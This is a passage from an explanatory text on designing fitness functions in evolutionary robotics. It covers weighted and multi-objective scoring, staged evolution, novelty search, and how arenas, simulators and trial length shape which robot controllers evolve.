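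A smoother gait can use more energy. A walking person's body rises and falls, exchanging height for speed much as a pendulum does. Walking with the knees bent deeply enough can eliminate that exchange, which makes walking take more energy. If a robot's body works in a similar way, a strong penalty for bobbing could favor a gait that an energy term would penalize, and the designer would have to decide which matters more.

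Designers can also encourage good posture without adding it to the score. Wolff, Pettersson and colleagues (2006) attached a supporting structure to a simulated two-legged robot with 14 joint movements, to guide evolution towards natural, human-like gaits. They later removed the support to test whether the best controller could walk without it. The support contained knowledge about posture that did not appear in the fitness function.

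### Adding or multiplying

When a score has more than one term, the designer has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another. Suppose distance and posture are each scored from 0 to 1. Gait A goes far with poor posture, and gait B is moderately good at both.

| Gait | Distance | Posture | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | **0.69** | 0.18 |
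| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.60 | **0.36** |

Gait B ranks higher with equal weights, but gait A ranks higher when distance has 70 percent of the weight. The ranking changes at four sevenths, or about 57 percent. A designer who chose 55 percent and one who chose 60 percent would probably both describe distance as slightly more important, yet they would select different gaits.

The weights in a sum also depend on the units. If a designer subtracts a tilt measured in degrees from a distance measured in metres, measuring the distance in centimetres instead makes it count a hundred times as much. In a product, the same change multiplies every robot's score by 100 and doesn't affect the ranking.

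The product still involves a judgement about the importance of each term, but the judgement is less visible because it lies in the shape of each factor. With the plain product, B scores twice as high as A. If the designer uses the cube root of posture instead, poor posture lowers the score less, and A beats B by 0.53 to 0.51. The square root in the Lausanne formula was such a choice.

Multiplying terms suits qualities that are useless on their own, such as good balance in a robot that never takes a step. It also penalizes unskilled robots more than adding does, because one very low factor hides progress in the others. In Gomi and Ide's formula, a robot that doubled its strides from 0.2 to 0.4 while scraping its belly on every step would score zero before and after. Adding the terms would reward the extra strides, but it would also reward a motionless robot for its balance.

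Trianni and López-Ibáñez argue that many tasks in evolutionary robotics have several objectives by nature, and that designers usually combine these into a single score before evolution starts. To do this well, a designer has to know how best to balance conflicting terms before seeing what any robot can do.

### Keeping the scores separate

Multi-objective selection lets the designer postpone that decision. It compares gaits by dominance, where one gait dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A goes further and B has better posture. B would dominate a third gait that scored 0.5 on both, because B scores higher on each. A would not, because its posture is worse than the third gait's.

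In a common version of the method, the computer gives the top rank to all the controllers that no other controller dominates. It sets them aside, gives the second rank to the undominated controllers among the rest, and continues until every controller has a rank. Controllers with better ranks have more offspring. Within a rank, the computer favors those that differ most from their neighbours, so that the population does not converge on a single compromise. At the end, the designer chooses from a set of controllers.

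The best possible set of compromises is called the Pareto front. Trianni and López-Ibáñez note that finding the true front is usually infeasible in evolutionary robotics, so researchers approximate it.

This kind of selection can keep gaits that no weighted sum would choose. For example, a gait D that scores 0.7 for distance and 0.35 for posture has better posture than A and goes further than B, so neither dominates it. But either A or B has a higher weighted total than D, whatever weights the designer chooses. If the designer decided after seeing the finished robots that a useful gait must score at least 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for posture, D would be the only suitable one of the three.

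It also removes the trap in the energy example. The robot that stands still uses less energy than the beginner, but the beginner goes further, so neither dominates the other and both can reproduce. The beginner's descendants may then evolve to use less energy. The motionless robot stays in the population because nothing can use less energy than it, but it no longer drives out the others.

Trianni and López-Ibáñez tested multi-objective selection in the three experiments described earlier, on exploring a maze, flocking, and gathering at beacons. They claim it has four benefits: a wider variety of behaviors, the ability to use scores that stand in for the real goal, less risk of settling on a poor solution too early, and a way around the bootstrap problem.

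The flocking experiment most closely resembles the difficulties with walking. A motionless group stays together easily, just as a motionless robot balances easily and saves energy, and weighted sums had produced such groups. Trianni and López-Ibáñez report that keeping the two scores separate helps evolution avoid this kind of early convergence.

None of the robots in the three experiments had to walk, so the results support the general method more than any particular combination of energy and posture terms. A robot-soccer team has since used multi-objective selection to improve a simulated robot's kick. The best settings sent the ball six times as far with half as much torso sway, so the designers did not have to choose between performance and stability.

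The method picks a winner less often as the number of scores grows. If two controllers have random, unrelated scores, the chance that one dominates the other is 50 percent with two scores and 12.5 percent with four, the number Gomi and Ide multiplied together. With four, most comparisons end without a winner, and much of the population can share the top rank, including robots that stand very still but do nothing else well. Real scores are usually related, so the exact figures will differ, but a designer cannot keep adding objectives and expect selection to work as well.

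A designer who keeps the scores separate still needs to know the task. Nelson and colleagues' reply about the four scores for Barlow's flight controllers applies here too. For a walking robot, somebody has to decide whether bobbing matters, whether to measure it by the torso's lowest point or by every dip, and whether the belly should be off the floor at all. Multi-objective selection only spares the designer from deciding in advance how to weigh those qualities against each other.

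## Starting with easier goals

A robot scored on walking distance earns some credit even if it walks poorly, but in many other tasks early robots earn none. Nelson and colleagues describe a robot that has to find objects, carry them to a nest and leave them there. Its fitness is the number of objects in the nest when the trial ends. If the objects are far apart in a complicated arena, a robot with random connections will almost never deliver one, so the whole first population scores zero.

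### No lead and a false lead

Suppose one random controller in a million can deliver an object. A population of 100 then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one that can. If none can, every controller gets the same score, so chance decides which ones reproduce, and their altered copies are about as unlikely to succeed as new random controllers. A run of 100 generations tests 10,000 controllers and has about a 1 percent chance of producing even one success. At the pace of the Lausanne experiment, a million trials would take about 11 months of continuous driving.

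A single success can end the bootstrap problem, in which every robot scores zero. When offspring are proportional to score, the only robot that scores above zero becomes the parent of the entire next generation. But some of its offspring must keep the skill. At the Lausanne mutation rate, only about 1 percent of the copies of a 20-number genome would have no mutations, so a skill that most mutations destroy could be lost in the next generation.

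Deception is a different problem, in which scores differ between robots and rise over the generations, but selecting for them leads away from the solution. This happens when robots are scored on closeness to a light but have to move away from it first. It also happened with Taylor and Massey's swimmers that pushed once and coasted.

More trials help with the bootstrap problem, because all that is missing is a lucky controller. They may do little against deception, because selection keeps removing the robots that have started in the right direction. A designer can also replace the bootstrap problem with deception by giving partial credit for getting closer to a goal. Unskilled robots then get different scores, but if getting closer is the wrong way to start, selection favors the wrong robots.

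### Evolving one skill at a time

Functional incremental evolution tackles the bootstrap problem by starting with an easier fitness function. It usually goes as follows:

1. The designer chooses a skill that some random controllers already show slightly, and writes a fitness function for it.
2. Evolution runs until the population has the skill.
3. The designer changes the function to reward something harder that builds on that skill.
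4. The next population starts from the controllers that have just evolved, and the process repeats until the robots can do the final task.

Suppose that delivering an object takes two skills. One random controller in 1,000 has the first, and one in 1,000 altered copies of a controller with the first skill also has the second. If the skills are independent, a designer would expect to test about a million random controllers to find one with both. Selecting for the first skill and then the second would take about 1,000 tests for each skill, or 2,000 in all. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the designer has correctly identified the two skills and that most altered copies keep the first.

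Changing the function can also remove the reward for an earlier skill. In 2001, Pasemann and colleagues evolved 30 neural networks for 100 generations to drive a Khepera robot around obstacles, then for another 100 to find a light. The first function rewarded speed and straightness. The second, as Nelson and colleagues summarise it, used only light sensor readings, but a robot still had to drive and avoid walls to reach the light. The best robots could back out of dead ends on the way. If the second task had been to turn towards a light on the spot, selection would not have favoured robots that could still drive.

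Lewis, Fagg and Solidum had already used stages for their six-legged robot in 1992. They first evolved an oscillator, a small circuit of artificial neurons that moves a single leg rhythmically, and rewarded its oscillation. They then evolved a network of these oscillators to coordinate the legs, and rewarded walking.

Their first stage shows why a walking robot can benefit from this approach. If one random circuit in ten gave a leg a usable rhythm, and each leg needed its own circuit, only one random robot in a million would have six usable legs, and those legs would still have to move in a workable order. Lewis and colleagues reported that staging made evolution converge faster, which was especially useful because a person scored every trial.

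Not everyone agreed that walking needed stages. Reeve concluded that staged evolution may be unnecessary for a general-purpose walking controller, and even inappropriate.

### From a wide target to a triangle

*Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes a three-stage experiment in enough detail to follow each change of fitness function. The robot was a cylinder 15 centimetres across that hung from a gantry, a movable frame above an arena. Software moved it as though it had two wheels. Its controller received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the camera image. The size and position of the patches evolved along with the wiring of the controller's neural network.

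The population was 30, and each generation took about an hour and a half. Every controller had four trials of about 25 seconds, starting in the same corner but facing different directions, and its fitness was the worst of the four scores. A controller that succeeded only when it started facing the target therefore scored badly.

In the first stage, the researchers covered most of one dark wall with a strip of white paper 150 centimetres wide. In the second, they replaced it with a strip 22 centimetres wide. The scores for these stages were

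$$E_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{20} Y_i \qquad\qquad E_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{20} (-d_i)$$

Here *Y* is the robot's distance from the wall opposite the target and *d* is its distance from the center of the target, each measured at 20 moments during the trial. A robot could do well on *E*₁ by reaching any part of the target wall, while *E*₂ required it to reach a particular spot. Both scores also rewarded arriving early, since the robot was then close to the target at more of the 20 moments.

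For the third stage, the researchers put up a white triangle and a white rectangle of the same height and width. A robot gained fitness for approaching the triangle, and the rate tripled once it was within a set distance. It lost fitness if it came within that distance of the rectangle.

| Target | Starting population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wide strip | 30 copies of one random controller | Very fit robots in fewer than 10 generations |
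| Narrow strip | Generation 12 from the wide strip | Reliable approach within 6 generations |
| Triangle beside a rectangle | Last generation from the narrow strip | Approached only the triangle after about 15 generations |

The first row does not show a bootstrap problem. Two runs that began with ordinary random populations had made little progress after 15 generations. Scores in these populations differed mostly because of noise, so a high score was a poor sign of a promising controller. The researchers then watched a random population themselves and found two robots that moved forward and changed their movement when the white target came into view. They filled the next population with copies of one of these robots, and evolution then progressed quickly.

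Choosing by eye allowed a kind of judgement that *E*₁ could not provide. Harvey and colleagues call their whole approach "human-directed evolution", and did not object to using different criteria at different times.

The move to the narrow strip shows why it matters which controllers seed the next stage. The robot that had scored best on the wide strip did very badly on the narrow one, while another member of the same population did much better. The common-sense rule of copying only the best scorer would have discarded the more useful robot. The researchers avoided this by carrying over the whole population.

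They also tried skipping the first stage and evolving the same copied controller directly on the narrow strip. High-scoring robots emerged after 15 generations. The staged run had taken 12 generations on the wide strip and up to six on the narrow one, so it saved no time, but its best robot could handle more situations. It could find the target from new starting positions, find smaller targets and targets of other shapes, and follow a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the arena. The best robots from the direct run did much worse on these tests. The comparison covered very few runs, and Harvey and colleagues say they cannot draw a statistically significant conclusion from it.

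### Walking first, obstacles later

In the experiment by Filliat, Kodjabachian and Meyer (1999), in *Evolution of neural controllers for locomotion and obstacle avoidance*, the stages corresponded to separate parts of the controller. They first evolved a neural network to make a six-legged robot walk. They then left that network in place and evolved a second one on top of it to steer the robot away from obstacles. Nelson and colleagues, who reconstructed the fitness functions from a verbal description, give them as

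$$F_1 = c_1 d + c_2 L \qquad\qquad F_2 = d_{collision}$$

*d* is the greatest distance the robot reached, *L* measures how strongly the controller activated the leg motors, and $d_{collision}$ is the distance covered before the first collision. *F*₁ gives some credit for moving the legs even if the robot goes nowhere. *F*₂ drops that credit but still requires walking, since a robot that avoids collisions by standing still covers no distance.

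The researchers ran both stages in simulation and then transferred the controllers successfully to the real robot. Nelson and colleagues could not establish how many generations each stage needed. It is also unclear whether the first stage was necessary. A random controller that shuffles forward a little scores above zero on *F*₂, so evolution might have been able to start with *F*₂.

A separate network for each skill protects the earlier skill from the later stage. With *F*₂ alone, evolution could change a good gait while searching for a way to avoid obstacles. *Evolution and Development of Modular Control Architectures for 1-D Locomotion* describes a forerunner of this method, in which a second network learned to switch a simulated six-legged walker on and off in response to outside signals. *NMODE* (2017) continues the idea with a method designed to connect small networks. The method evolved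 walking for a six-legged machine in about ten generations, then extended the controller in later stages.

### A comparison with direct evolution

In 1997, Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen compared staged and direct evolution in a simulated hunt, where a neural network controlled an agent that had to catch prey. In the staged version, the prey stood still at first, then got a head start, and then moved faster and faster. In the direct version, the agents faced the hardest prey from the beginning.

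Staged evolution produced hunters that were more effective and coped better with new situations. Gomez and Miikkulainen observed that direct evolution on such tasks often settles on mechanical habits, such as moving back and forth, which help a little but do not generalise. Such a population has passed the bootstrap stage, so its difficulty is closer to deception.

They also had to keep a population that had specialised in one stage from being too uniform to adapt to the next. They did this with Delta coding, which evolves a new population of changes to the best existing solution. This makes the population varied again without losing what the earlier stages achieved.

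The experiment is good evidence for starting with an easier task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the fitness function. The agents had to catch prey throughout, and the changes were mainly to the prey, so this would count as staging by changing the surroundings under Nelson and colleagues' scheme.

### Who chooses the route?

Ordinarily, the designer specifies what a good robot does, and evolution searches for a way to achieve it. Nelson and colleagues object that a designer who uses functional stages "must also structure the search path". This may restrict evolution so much that the robots discover nothing new, and for a difficult task there is no guarantee that the designer can find a suitable sequence. Huizinga and Clune (2018), in *Evolving Multimodal Robot Behavior via Many Stepping Stones*, agree that an effective order is difficult to choose and add that a poor one can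 make learning worse.

The objection applies most clearly to a 1997 project in which Lee and colleagues wanted a Khepera to push a box to a light. They evolved one program to push the box in a straight line and another to drive around it. The score for driving around the box rewarded the robot for keeping the reading of one side sensor close to a chosen value. They then evolved a third program to switch between the first two, and scored it on how close the box was to the light. The designers had already limited the robot to pushing and circling, the skills they had decided it needed, but this last score, viewed alone, would seem to leave it free to solve the task in any way. Nelson and colleagues note that only the pushing and circling programs ran on a real robot.

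Lewis and colleagues prescribed somewhat less. Their first stage required the legs to move rhythmically, which ruled out irregular movement, but evolution still had to find how to coordinate them. Filliat and colleagues likewise decided that obstacle avoidance would be added to a finished walk. The gait and the use of sensors therefore could not evolve together as a single system, which might have produced a gait that changed its rhythm near a wall.

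The objection is much weaker for Harvey and colleagues' experiment. Their functions specified where the robot should go, but not how to recognise the target or steer towards it. The robot that learned to tell the shapes apart used only two patches of the image. It turned on the spot while both were dark and drove straight ahead when only one particular patch was bright. As it approached the rectangle, both patches became bright and it turned away. With the triangle, the patches were placed so that a small turn soon made one of them dark again, and the robot kept moving towards the triangle. Nothing in the three functions hinted at comparing the brightness of two patches in this way.

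A software error disabled the touch sensors, and one of the disconnected inputs produced random noise. The best robot on the narrow strip evolved to use that noise in the circuit that made it turn in search of the target. The error also made the first stage harder than planned, because the robots had to avoid walls by vision alone.

The number of stages does not reliably show how much of the solution the designer has supplied. Three stages that reward reaching increasingly difficult targets can leave more for evolution to find than a single function that prescribes the rhythm of every leg. But the designer of a sequence of targets still has to guess which skill leads to the next. That guess can be wrong, as it was for the champion that mastered the wide strip but failed on the narrow one.

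### Changing from partial credit to winning

A designer can also use the easier function only until the robots achieve their first successes, and then let them compete. In *Competitive relative performance evaluation of neural controllers for competitive game playing*, Nelson, Grant and Henderson evolved teams of robots to play Capture the Flag, in which a team wins when one of its robots gets close enough to the other team's goal. They observed that many controllers may never show any detectable skill in a trial of limited length. They therefore set up the game so that even a very poor controller would sometimes beat opponents no better than itself.

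Every controller in the population played every other one twice, swapping starting positions for the second game. The pair of games then earned points as follows:

| Result or behavior | Points |
|---|---|
| Winning both games | 20 |
| Winning one and drawing the other | 15 |
| Winning one and losing the other | 10 |
| Drawing both, but finishing closer to the opponent's goal each time | 2 |
| Driving one or both wheels backward throughout | −10 |
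| Getting permanently stuck | −2 |

The two points for a better draw let selection favor progress among robots that cannot yet win. The penalties removed behaviors that had halted earlier evolution. These terms contain knowledge about the task, but once robots start winning, points for victories outweigh those for draws.

One controller, which had evolved for 366 generations in a population of only six, had learned to avoid walls and to keep away from its own goal. Other controllers learned to block opponents, chase them or guard a goal, though each usually relied on only two or three such skills. The scoring rewarded none of these skills separately.

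In *Using direct competition to select for competent controllers in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson and Grant (2006) began with a bootstrap score that rewarded controllers for travelling far. As soon as any controller could win a game, they switched to scoring game results alone, with 1.5 points for a win, −0.5 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

They needed the first score because if no controller can win, every game is a draw. After ten games, every controller has −5 points, so selection cannot tell them apart. But if one controller wins a single game and draws the other nine, it has −3 points, while its defeated opponent has −5.5 and the rest still have −5. From then on, selection can use the differences in game points.

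The point values also favor robots that take risks over robots that hide. A controller that wins two games in ten and loses eight scores −5 points, the same as one that draws all ten. A controller that wins more than one game in five therefore outscores one that always draws.

This method partly overcomes the objection to stages, because the designer supplies only one easy goal and a test for when to abandon it, and improving opponents then make the task harder. Removing the bootstrap score also prevents it from competing with the real goal later. However, the first winners come from a population that has already learned to travel far, so strategies of staying near home may start at a disadvantage. The method also requires a task with a winner. A robot that carries objects to a nest has no natural opponent, although a designer could invent a contest between two collectors.

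### Selecting for difference

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a more radical method, novelty search, mainly to deal with deception. It ignores progress towards the goal during evolution and rewards each robot for behaving differently from the others. Doncieux added such a reward to the main score, whereas novelty search uses it instead of the main score.

The designer first chooses how to describe a behavior as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it finished. The computer then compares each robot's description with those of the current population and with an archive of behaviors that were new when they first appeared. The robot's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

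$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the robot's behaviour and each *μ* is the behaviour of a neighbour. With *k* set to 3, a robot that finishes 5 centimetres from each of its three nearest neighbours has a novelty of 5. One that finishes 80, 90 and 100 centimetres from its nearest three has a novelty of 90, even if it is further from the exit. Its offspring will probably finish near the same place, so that place soon stops being novel and selection favours robots that finish elsewhere. Because of the archive, the population can't earn the same reward again by returning to places it has already visited.

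Lehman and Stanley tested this in a maze with dead ends that brought a robot close to the exit without letting it out. Evolution solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs when they rewarded closeness to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they used novelty search. Rewarding closeness kept robots in the dead ends, but novelty search stopped favoring robots that finished in a dead end once enough others had finished there.

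They then tried a two-legged simulated robot. A trial lasted up to 15 seconds and ended early if the robot fell. One set of runs rewarded distance from the starting point. The other rewarded novelty, with behavior described by where the robot's center of mass was at each second of the trial. Over 50 runs of each method, the results were:

| | Rewarding distance | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best walker from each run | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
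| Standard deviation between runs | 1.04 m | 2.57 m |
| Greatest distance in any run | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |

Novelty search produced walkers that went 40 percent further on average, although it never rewarded distance itself. Lehman and Stanley's explanation is that a robot beginning to swing its legs may fall over almost at once, while one that throws itself forward covers more ground. A distance score favors the robot that throws itself forward, but novelty search can keep the one that swings its legs because it falls in a new way, and its descendants may turn the swing into a step.

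The results of novelty search also varied much more between runs, so a researcher who could do only one run might still get a poor result. The method doesn't use a score for progress during evolution, but somebody still has to measure distance to know which evolved robot walks best.

The designer's most important choice is how to describe behavior. A record of where the body goes suits walking very well, because all robots that stay in one place have almost the same record. Once the population has tried the various ways of falling near the start, the main way to be different is to travel. If the record contained joint angles instead, a robot could remain novel by changing from one strange pose to another without going anywhere.

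The wrong description can bring back the bootstrap problem. If a designer described the object-collecting robot by how many objects it delivered, every robot in the first population would be described as "zero", and all would be equally novel. Recording where each robot went would give selection some differences to work with, but only because the designer had guessed that exploring the arena helps a robot find objects. Doncieux distinguishes general descriptions from task-specific ones, but a general one, such as the robot's path, can also contain a useful hint.

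Too much variety in behavior also makes novelty search less effective. The two-legged robot's record had up to 30 numbers, two coordinates for each second. If each number could take ten clearly different values, there would be 10³⁰ possible records, far more than any search could try. The robot's body and gravity rule out nearly all of them, which is part of why the method works. The maze walls similarly limited what robots could do. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the distance score.

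They later applied the method to simulated creatures whose bodies could also evolve. A random body is new but can almost never move, so rewarding only novelty in body shape would mostly have produced useless creatures. They therefore also rewarded performance, but compared each creature only with others that had similar bodies, so that a promising but slow design did not have to compete with the fastest one in the population.

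## Knowledge hidden in the environment, the trial and the designer's retries

A designer can also steer evolution without changing the fitness function. If a robot must visit a charger to keep running, or starts every trial with an object already in its gripper, some behaviors score higher than others even though no term in the function measures them. Two experiments with the same fitness function can therefore give evolution very different amounts of help.

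### A battery, a lamp and a corner

For their harder task, Floreano and Mondada dropped the straightness factor from the Lausanne formula and kept the other two:

$$\Phi = V\,(1-i)$$

These reward speed and distance from walls, and the evolved robots achieved both. They also drove back to a charging station in one corner of the arena, usually just before their batteries ran out.

The arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres and stood in a dark room. A black patch with a radius of about 8 centimetres marked the charger, and a small tower of lamps shone above it. Each robot began with a full simulated battery, which lasted 50 time steps, or about 20 seconds. Driving onto the black patch recharged it instantly. The trial ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps if the robot kept recharging. The computer divided the robot's total points by 150, however long the robot had lasted.

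The table applies these rules to four idealised robots. The two that drive around earn 0.7 per step, because Floreano and Mondada estimated that a real robot could score at most about 0.7 in this arena.

| Robot | Steps survived | Points per step | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spins in the middle and never recharges | 50 | 1 | **0.33** |
| Drives around and never recharges | 50 | 0.7 | **0.23** |
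| Drives around and recharges in time | 150 | 0.7 | **0.70** |
| Parks on the charger | 150 | 0 | **0** |

Returning to the charger triples the score of a robot that drives around, although the formula doesn't mention the charger. The charger's position also matters. In a corner, the proximity sensors respond strongly to the walls, which brings the score close to zero, and Floreano and Mondada also gave no points on the charger's black patch. If they had put the charger in the middle and counted points there, a robot could have spun on top of it for the whole trial and scored 1.

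They also gave the neural network what it needed to find the charger. Its inputs included the battery level, the brightness of the floor and two readings of the surrounding light, and the lamps above the charger were the only lights in the room.

Floreano and Mondada seem too generous in describing finding the charger and returning on time as goals that the robot created for itself, since they had built a world that strongly rewarded returning. But they had not specified how or when the robot should return, and their tests of the best robot show how much evolution added. It typically returned with about a tenth of its charge left, less than two seconds before it would have stopped. When they placed it at four points equally far from the charger, it avoided the black patch if its battery was full and drove straight there if it was nearly empty. With the lamps off, it crossed the arena and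 turned at the walls much as usual, then spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle, apparently looking for the light.

They suggested repeating the experiment without a fitness function, by copying the robots that lived longest. In the same arena, that rule would presumably favor robots that parked on the charger, so their short formula was still needed to make robots leave it.

The survey by Nelson and colleagues gives a running time of ten hours for 240 generations of 100 controllers. That would leave 1.5 seconds per trial, less than the five seconds of random driving between controllers. The original paper gives ten days, or 36 seconds per trial, which fits a 20-second battery, the random driving and some extra time for robots that recharged. Generations took about 45 minutes at first and became longer as more robots found the charger. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the same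 experiment would have taken about six years with the Khepera's real battery, which ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge.

### Three ways to train a peg-clearing robot

Nolfi and Nakamura both evolved peg-clearing robots, Nolfi with an elaborate scoring procedure and Nakamura with a single measure of time:

$$F = t_{max} - t_{finish}$$

where $t_{finish}$ is the time at which the robot completed the task and $t_{max}$ is the time allowed. A robot that doesn't finish earns nothing, which invites the bootstrap problem. Nakamura avoided it by changing where the trial began:

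| Start of the trial | What the robot still has to do | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Peg already in the gripper | Carry it to the edge and drop it | 100 |
| Peg directly in front of the gripper | Pick it up, then the same | 400 |
| Robot at a random position | Find it, then the same | 100 |

Nakamura thus taught the task backwards, starting with its last step. This order has an advantage over many sequences of changing fitness functions because each new stage still requires everything the robots have learned. A robot that forgot how to drop a peg while learning to pick one up would score zero.

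Nakamura's formula contains nothing about pegs or grippers, but only someone who already knew a workable way to do the task could have chosen those starting positions. Nakamura put into the setup much of the knowledge that Nolfi put into the score. Nelson and colleagues classify Nakamura's formula by itself as aggregate, but add that choosing the training environments required knowledge of a feasible solution and restricted what could evolve.

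The two projects also differed in their controllers. Nakamura's paper, *Evolutionary construction of behavior arbitration mechanisms based on dynamically-rearranging neural networks*, used the peg task to test a network that can rearrange itself. Some of the success on that task may have come from the network rather than the simple score or the staged starts.

Nolfi had also tried a much simpler score in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots* (1996). Robots earned fitness for each peg they released outside the arena and much less for picking one up. Each controller had 15 trials in an arena with five pegs, and evolution ran for 1,000 generations.

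At first, robots that were already carrying a peg failed to steer around the others. Nolfi added a penalty for this, but it didn't work well because the situation seldom arose during training. If a loaded robot meets another peg on one trip in 20, for example, a robot that always hits these pegs will do so less than once on average in 15 trips, and the penalty will make little difference to its chance of reproducing. Nolfi then put a new peg in front of the robot every time it picked one up, instead of increasing the penalty. Every trip now tested whether the robot could avoid pegs. This was much more effective than the penalty, but the change doesn't appear in the final fitness function.

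Some of the solution was already in the robot's controls, so evolution had to discover when to grip a peg but not how to grip it. One of the network's outputs started a ready-made routine in which the robot backed up slightly, closed the gripper and raised its arm. Another started a similar routine for letting go.

Nolfi tested a further piece of designer knowledge by comparing five network layouts. In one, Nolfi divided the controller by hand into a module for an empty gripper and a module for a full one, which seemed the most reasonable division. In another, pairs of modules competed to control each motor, and evolution determined which module took over in each situation. Nolfi evolved ten controllers with each layout and tested them on a real Khepera. Seven of the ten with competing modules cleared all five pegs without a mistake, compared with one or two of the ten for every other layout,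 including the one divided by hand. The hand division was apparently not the most useful one for the robot. In the successful controllers, the modules didn't correspond to sub-tasks such as approaching a peg or avoiding a wall.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge such hidden knowledge and suggest that it might deserve its own study. They leave it out of their ranking because the fitness function contains the most explicit and varied knowledge, and because many of the robots were alike. More than half of the projects used wheeled robots that steer by driving the wheels on each side at different speeds. This similarity is a fair reason to ignore the choice of robot, which gives most projects similar help, but a weaker reason to ignore training environments, which can differ as much as Nolfi's and Nakamura's.

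### Adding obstacles

Nakamura's method is an example of environmental incremental evolution because it keeps the score fixed and makes the starts increasingly hard. Nelson and colleagues found little work of this kind. They expect it to constrain robots less than a sequence of fitness functions would, but say it is unclear how much the chosen environments shape the final controllers.

Their other main example is an experiment by Miglino and colleagues (1998), who evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera to reach a goal behind an obstacle and then transferred them to a real Khepera. For the first 200 generations, the obstacle was a simple wall. For the next 200, it was a dead end, so the robot had to back away from the goal before reaching it. Networks with and without internal feedback both learned the task, but those with feedback reached the goal faster.

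Learning to go around a wall gives a robot some practice in not driving straight at the goal, so the wall is a sensible preparation for the dead end. The sequence worked, but Nelson and colleagues don't mention a comparison group that faced the dead end from the start, so their account doesn't show that the sequence was necessary.

At any moment, the score in this experiment was either the robot's closeness to the goal or the Lausanne formula, which rewards fast, straight driving away from walls. A project can therefore count as environmental incremental and still prescribe much of the robot's behavior in its formula.

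Floreano and Mondada tried two ways of adding small round obstacles to the charging arena. With obstacles present from the beginning, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. They then let the robots learn to find the charger before adding the obstacles, which helped only a little. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the charger from just a few starting positions. The researchers doubted that their method would work in harsher surroundings and thought that robots might cope better if they could also learn during their lifetimes.

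Another way to ease robots into a hard environment is to include easier ones in every evaluation. Trianni and Dorigo (2006) evolved groups of connected robots to travel together without falling into holes. If any robot fell in, the whole group scored zero for that trial. But each group was tested in three arenas, two of which had no holes, so groups that had only learned to move together could still score above zero overall. The designers didn't have to decide when to introduce the arena with holes, because the robots faced it from the start.

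### Floors and simulators

The floor can also shape which gaits evolve, as a fitness term does. In 2000, Hornby and colleagues evolved gaits on physical AIBOs. By altering the training environment, they got gaits that worked on different surfaces and on different copies of the robot. Sony used one of the evolved gaits in the AIBO it sold to the public.

If the score is based on speed, for example, a robot that barely lifts its feet loses nothing on a smooth floor, but on rough ground it catches its toes and slows down. Selection on rough ground therefore favors higher steps, even though no term measures step height. The designer has to choose roughness that resembles what the robot will meet later. Floreano and Urzelai make this point about two common methods of producing robust controllers, adding noise and testing robots in several environments. Both require the designer to know in advance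 which changes would cause the controller to fail.

Nick Jakobi built a whole approach to simulation on that kind of knowledge. Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, summarise how to make what they call a minimal simulation:

1. The designer identifies a small set of interactions between the robot and the world that are enough to produce the desired behavior, and models them.
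2. Everything else in the simulator varies at random from trial to trial, so much that the only practical strategy is to ignore it.
3. The modelled interactions also vary, enough to cover the differences between the model and reality, but not so much that nothing can evolve.

Suppose a quirk of the simulator offers a shortcut that wouldn't exist in reality. One controller depends on the shortcut, scoring 1 when the shortcut works and 0.2 when it doesn't. Another controller ignores it and always scores 0.7. In an ordinary simulator the shortcut works every time, so the first controller ranks higher. If the designer adds random variation that spoils the shortcut in half the trials, the first controller averages only 0.6 and the second ranks higher, even though the fitness function hasn't changed.

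Minimal simulations run quickly because they leave out much of the real world's detail. Jakobi and colleagues expected controllers that scored reliably in them to transfer to real robots almost always, and Jakobi's eight-legged walker did transfer. According to Nelson and colleagues, Jakobi's simulator reproduced only the dynamics that the designer thought relevant to a good solution and gave robots a very low score for anything else. This method prevents cheating, but it also kept evolution from finding any unexpected gait that would have worked well on the real robot. The fitness function also prescribed how to respond to each obstacle, so the designer had specified much of the solution in both the simulator and the fitness function.

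Choosing the first set of interactions becomes harder as tasks become more complex, because there are more interactions and someone has to work out which ones matter before evolution has produced any solutions. For this reason, Silva, Duarte and colleagues, in *The Case for Engineering the Evolution of Robot Controllers*, doubt that minimal simulations will scale.

### When the trial stops

Trial length can also change which behavior selection favors in tasks other than walking. In Floreano and Mondada's charging arena, a battery lasted 50 steps, and robots that recharged could live for up to 150. If every trial had stopped after 50 steps and the points had been divided by 50, no robot would have needed to recharge. The robot that spun in the middle would have scored 1, and the robot that drove around and could find its charger would have scored 0.7. Selection would have favored spinning,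 even with the same formula, arena and battery.

A rule that ends the trial early can have similar effects. Hoffmann and Pfister (1996) evolved a robot to reach a goal without hitting anything, and stopped the trial if it crashed. According to Nelson and colleagues' summary, a robot that crashed scored the fraction of the allowed time it had survived, while a robot that didn't crash scored the fraction of the distance to the goal it had covered. With a limit of 100 steps, a robot that crashes at step 60 scores 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a robot that gets halfway to the goal safely. With a limit of 200 steps, the same crash scores only 0.3, so the safe robot scores higher even if it gets no further in the extra time.

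After 30 generations, the best controllers reached the goal without a collision in about half of their trials. Nelson and colleagues suggest that evolution may have stopped too soon. Another possible explanation is that the summarised formula could give a higher score for surviving most of the trial than for partial progress.

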